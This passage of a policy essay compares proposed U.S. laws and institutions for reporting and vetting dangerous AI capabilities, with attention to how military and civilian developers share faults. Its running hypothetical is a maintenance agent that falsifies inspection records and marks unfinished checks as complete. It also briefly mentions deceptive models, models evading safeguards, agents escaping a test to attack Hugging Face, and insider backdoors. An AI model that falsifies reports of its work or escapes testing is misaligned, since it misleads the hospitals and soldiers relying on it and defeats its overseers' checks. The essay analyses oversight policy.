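*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. Anyone who discovers one, such as a company's tester or an independent researcher, could act as a "finder" and report it to a "coordinator", a government office that Congress would choose. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. Reporting could be voluntary or compulsory. The design borrows from the private reporting of software flaws.

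In one example, a company discovers before release that its model is good at hacking. The coordinator brings in government agencies and other developers, and together they use the model to find weak points in critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves a freely available biology program so that it gives real help in designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw a program that people have already downloaded, so governments follow its progress and prepare countermeasures.

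O'Brien and colleagues, writing while the 2023 order was in force, thought its reporting system limited what the government could do with the information. No agency was clearly responsible for newer risks, such as models that deceive people, so they wanted a lead agency for each type of danger. Each report would then reach someone who had to deal with it. The coordinator would add to existing contacts without replacing them.

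Many of the experts interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If a reporting duty is vague, companies that fear punishment for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. Others may withhold reports that don't clearly qualify because they fear losing legal protection.

The Army team could be a finder if Congress included military testers. Once somebody had written a version of the report without the secret data, the coordinator could alert the developer and a health agency. But a false maintenance record isn't obviously a dangerous capability, though it might count as one if the coordinator treated it as deception. Even then, the coordinator couldn't order a repair.

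### Duties on the Pentagon and its suppliers

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, covers military users as well as companies. An official ranked under secretary of defence or higher would have to approve each high-consequence use in writing. These uses include helping to choose targets for lethal attacks, and others that could kill someone if the system malfunctioned. The official would have to make sure that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, recorded its known limits and set up logs for investigators.

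The bill would also add a reporting clause to contracts with frontier developers. Developers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would send each report to several of its own offices, including the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, and could also send it to other federal departments.

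Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks developed the reporting part further in a second bill, S. 5601, introduced on September 29. It covers suppliers with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). To be covered, a supplier must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

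Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would require suppliers to disclose who can access their models' weights and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. Suppliers would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. The bill has gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

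Banks is mainly worried about spies. In October he wrote to the defence secretary that an insider at an AI company could steal a model or plant a backdoor in a military system, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The letter cited a former Google engineer who was convicted in January of stealing AI secrets to benefit businesses in China.

Gillibrand's June bill would let the approving official keep the helicopter agent out of service. If the fault met the bill's definition of an incident, the Pentagon would also have to notify the armed services committees of Congress within seven days. But the reporting section doesn't require the Pentagon to notify the developer. If an Army engineer told the developer about the fault and the developer confirmed it, the developer might then have to report it back to the Pentagon, and the hospitals might still not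 hear about it.

### Review before release

Proposals for a vetting body are older than today's AI models. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, covered several. One was to create review boards, like those that approve medical experiments on people, with the power to restrict or forbid AI research. The American judge Richard Posner had suggested a federal board that could forbid any scientific project posing an undue risk to human survival. Such boards judge plans, so they could easily miss an ability that appears only after training. A university's board would also have no authority over a company or an army laboratory.

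U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Its staff would run classified tests and give the developer a formal report.

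The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no passing standard, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even after a terrible report. The Department of Energy would therefore be more a compulsory tester than a vetting body. But the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into active regulation, and noted that it provided no new money.

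Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler went further in November 2026 with the American AI Security Act. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether powerful models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

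This kind of review would come too early to catch the helicopter fault, because the model is already on sale. The NSA also wouldn't be looking for false records. The bill could slow the repair, because developers would need a new review after any substantial modification. If the repair counted as one, hospitals might wait 30 to 60 days for it. An exception for urgent repairs would solve this, although the NSA would have to check that the developer hadn't changed anything else.

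Under other proposals, regulators would intervene at different stages. In the previous U.S. Congress, senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office that would oversee frontier models, certain chips and companies that rent out computing power. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve large training runs in advance. The developer would first make a structured case that the run was safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do.

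Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both bills. A fault that falsifies 1.5% of inspection records is serious but probably wouldn't justify a suspension or a shutdown.

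### A single joint project

Belfield's proposal is the most far-reaching. The United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership to train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

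*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related government institution for defending against hostile AI, one that could work inside AI companies while protecting their trade secrets. Agencies and companies would have to work closely together because defenders may need to combine secret government data with expensive commercial models.

In a joint project, the Army's testers could tell the model's builders about the false records the same day, since both would have clearances. The hospitals would be in a weaker position, because the project's managers would have to admit a fault in what might be the only frontier model available, and a hospital that lost confidence in it would have no rival to turn to. The NPOESS weather satellites were also a warning about tying military and civilian agencies with different priorities to one expensive product.

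| Design | Who must report the Army's finding? | When does the developer hear? | Who can act for the hospitals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Nobody | When it finds the fault itself | The developer |
| Clearinghouse | The Army, if the law covers it | When the coordinator forwards the report | The developer and health agencies, by choice |
| Gillibrand's June bill | The Pentagon, to Congress, within seven days | No deadline | The developer, if somebody tells it |
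| NSA review | Nobody | No deadline | The developer, though a repair may need a new review |
| Joint project | Depends on its rules | Perhaps the same day | The project's managers |

The designs that give a clearing body the most power are therefore not the most useful for sharing information between military and civilian developers. A vetting body could stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone make weapons, but it might do nothing about a fault that an Army sergeant notices in a model a year after its release.

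### What Congress may pass

The annual defence bill is the most likely way for some of these military duties to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The House and Senate each had a version by July (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), but in mid-November they still had to negotiate a joint text (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Much of the late pressure to add AI provisions concerned chip sales to China. The Senate's leader hadn't released the final text by December 3, so it was unclear whether suppliers would face any new reporting duty. A June amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) would only have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on threats from spies and insiders.

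The next Congress may be more willing to regulate. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports. But Trump, whose June order ruled out its use for licensing, can veto a bill. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

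### Arguments for compulsion

A law would cover developers that don't volunteer. The developers most reluctant to let the government test their models may be the ones with the worst results, so a voluntary system is likely to miss some of the most important cases.

A legal duty also treats competitors equally. If only Google reports that its model falsifies records, a hospital may switch to a rival whose model has the same fault. When every company has to report, each risks losing fewer customers by being candid. The duty might protect suppliers from the Pentagon's displeasure too, because an official would find it hard to blame one company for a disclosure that the law required from all. A supplier with an unusually bad record would still suffer, so it would have a reason to keep its reports vague.

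The best argument for deciding the government's powers in advance is that it may need to act quickly in an emergency. The government already intervenes without a vetting law. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. The Commerce Department withdrew the Anthropic order at the end of the month but said it might reconsider. Lau and colleagues report that critics objected to this kind of improvised action. A good law could specify who may suspend a model, what evidence they need and how soon a court can review the decision.

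Some developers support mandatory testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing that outside organisations be required to carry out tests. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than new competitors can, so their support is partly self-interested.

### Arguments against it

Mandatory clearing would delay releases. Suppose five developers each release four covered models a year and make two substantial modifications. The NSA would then have 30 reviews a year. If each took 30 days, it would be working on two or three at any time, and if each took 60 days, about five. That seems manageable for a well-staffed agency. If the NSA lacked staff, the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would allow developers to release models unreviewed. Congress could instead prohibit release without a decision, but understaffing would then delay every new model, including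 ones that are better at defending networks.

A vetting body could also come to serve the people it supervises. Zelikow and colleagues say that companies shouldn't evaluate their own work, but accept that government agencies may lack the expertise to do all the evaluation themselves. A body that relied on OpenAI to explain its models and supply the tests might end up accepting OpenAI's view of what was safe. The body could also come under the influence of the security agencies, as NIST did when it accepted the NSA's random-number generator.

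Collecting the models in one place would attract spies. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could request the weights of every covered model, so a single break-in might give a foreign government all of them. Testing models on the companies' own computers would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the testers would still know each model's weaknesses.

Political misuse is harder to prevent with good engineering. During a contract dispute, the government could delay the developer's new model and call the delay a safety review. This worry seems reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a judge found was punishment for criticism. But the Pentagon did that without a vetting body. Requiring such a body to give written reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals might make this abuse harder than it is today, if courts were willing to scrutinize national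 security claims.

Finally, rules about release may encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a developer to join the testing programme as soon as it took steps to start training, but its ban covers only models that leave the developer's custody. A company that cooperated could still use a model for its own research before the tests were finished. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, where a rule about release might not have applied. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does cover internal use. To detect secret training runs, Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is doing unreported work, but it doesn't reveal what the work is. Even so, the Pentagon would probably not allow this in its classified data centres.

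### Who would vet the military's own models?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That would probably cover a frontier model that a company sold to the Pentagon, but probably not one that the Pentagon built for itself, because it would never be sold. The bill also forbids a "person" to release an untested model, and American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government. The strictest duties would therefore fall on civilian developers, and a purely military model might face no outside check.

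Making the military pass the same tests wouldn't work either. A civilian model that can break into a power company's computers has failed a safety test, but Cyber Command might want a model because it can do that. An examiner of military models would instead have to ask whether the model does what its operators tell it to, whether it stays inside the network, whether it invents records, and whether a thief can copy it. Civilian developers would also most like to know the answers to these questions.

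Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has both, and it knows what foreign hackers are trying to do, so it is a natural choice for testing AI models' hacking ability. The agency could presumably examine a military model without moving it to another building.

But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it would be judging its own department's systems. It might also keep quiet about a flaw that it could use for spying, as it did with EternalBlue, and foreign customers could suspect this even when it wasn't true. The NSA also has no particular reason to care about hospital records. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, Commerce would write the regulations and the NSA would apply them, which partly answers the complaint that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it.

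Hawley and Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy, which is outside the Pentagon and whose laboratories have long experience with secret tests. But the department is developing AI for national security, so it too would sometimes be examining its own work.

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have government-funded research centres check the tests. That wouldn't solve this problem either, because the Pentagon would choose the centres, which makes them a weak safeguard for its own models.

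Dividing the work looks more promising. A civilian body whose inspectors have security clearances could examine the commercial model that a military system is built on and receive reports of its faults. The Pentagon would decide whether a particular weapon or planning tool was good enough to use, and Congress would see a summary of the evidence, roughly as Gillibrand's June bill proposes. The bill requires notice 15 days before the first use of a new category of high-consequence AI, but allows notice up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The 1958 aviation law made a similar exception for military emergencies.

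The inspectors would need a legal right to enter classified sites, and someone outside the Pentagon would have to settle disputes about what they could tell the developer. Otherwise the civilian body would be responsible for shared models but unable to see the failures that occur only in military use. A president determined to protect the Pentagon could still overrule any agency under presidential control, so much would depend on how closely the congressional committees monitored the process.

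### Would military standards lower civilian ones?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a more basic objection to the military's influence. They argue that society has to decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can test whether a system is safe enough. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian power plants. Starr suggested that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and wanted designers to aim far lower. But he thought that in a democracy, engineers should only measure the risk and let others choose the limit.

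Starr also observed that military organisations tend to judge risk by its effect on the survival of the whole, and give less weight to each person. That can make sense in war, when an army facing defeat might accept an agent that falsifies 1.5% of inspection records if it gets many more helicopters into the air. At the same rate, a hospital that makes 10,000 safety checks a month would have about 150 false records. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that military safety standards can become precedents for civilian ones. They argue that fear of losing an AI race with China is already leading developers and officials to accept weaker evidence of safety for military AI.

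This is a strong objection to having one pass mark, especially one set by the NSA or the Pentagon, but a much weaker objection to sharing test results. The Army could report the 1.5% figure, and a health regulator could decide it was far too high for hospitals. Zelikow and colleagues likewise think evaluators should inform the balance between risk and benefit but leave the decision to democratic government. Civilian practice can also influence the military, as Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge. For example, strict civilian rules for testing medical software might give the Army a better way to test its maintenance agent.

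### The case for separation

Some of these conflicts would disappear if military and civilian developers had less to do with each other. Campion (2025), in *The Multiverse of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that technology companies with defence contracts separate their military and civilian AI work more firmly. One example is Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The work was presented as civilian modernisation, but critics feared it would support military operations. A clear division would make it easier to tell what a system was for and who was responsible for the results.

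Separation has practical advantages too. Fewer civilian staff would learn military secrets, so spies would have fewer people to recruit. A quarrel over weapons would be less likely to interrupt work on a hospital product. The civilian team could refuse a request from the Pentagon without risking the whole company's reputation.

If a company's military and civilian teams start from the same model, both versions inherit its faults, however carefully the company separates the teams. For a separate model, the military would need to have one trained from scratch. That would be very expensive, and the military would lose whatever the company learned from its millions of civilian users. Even then, both models might pick up the same fault from similar data or training methods.

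Campion's recommendations also ask researchers in different universities and countries to share more about AI vulnerabilities and how to defend against them, so Campion isn't calling for silence between the military and civilian sides. A company could follow both pieces of advice by giving its military and civilian teams different staff, data and managers, and letting a small group of cleared engineers carry fault reports between them. In the helicopter case, one of those engineers could tell the civilian team that the model sometimes marks unfinished checks as complete, without mentioning helicopters.
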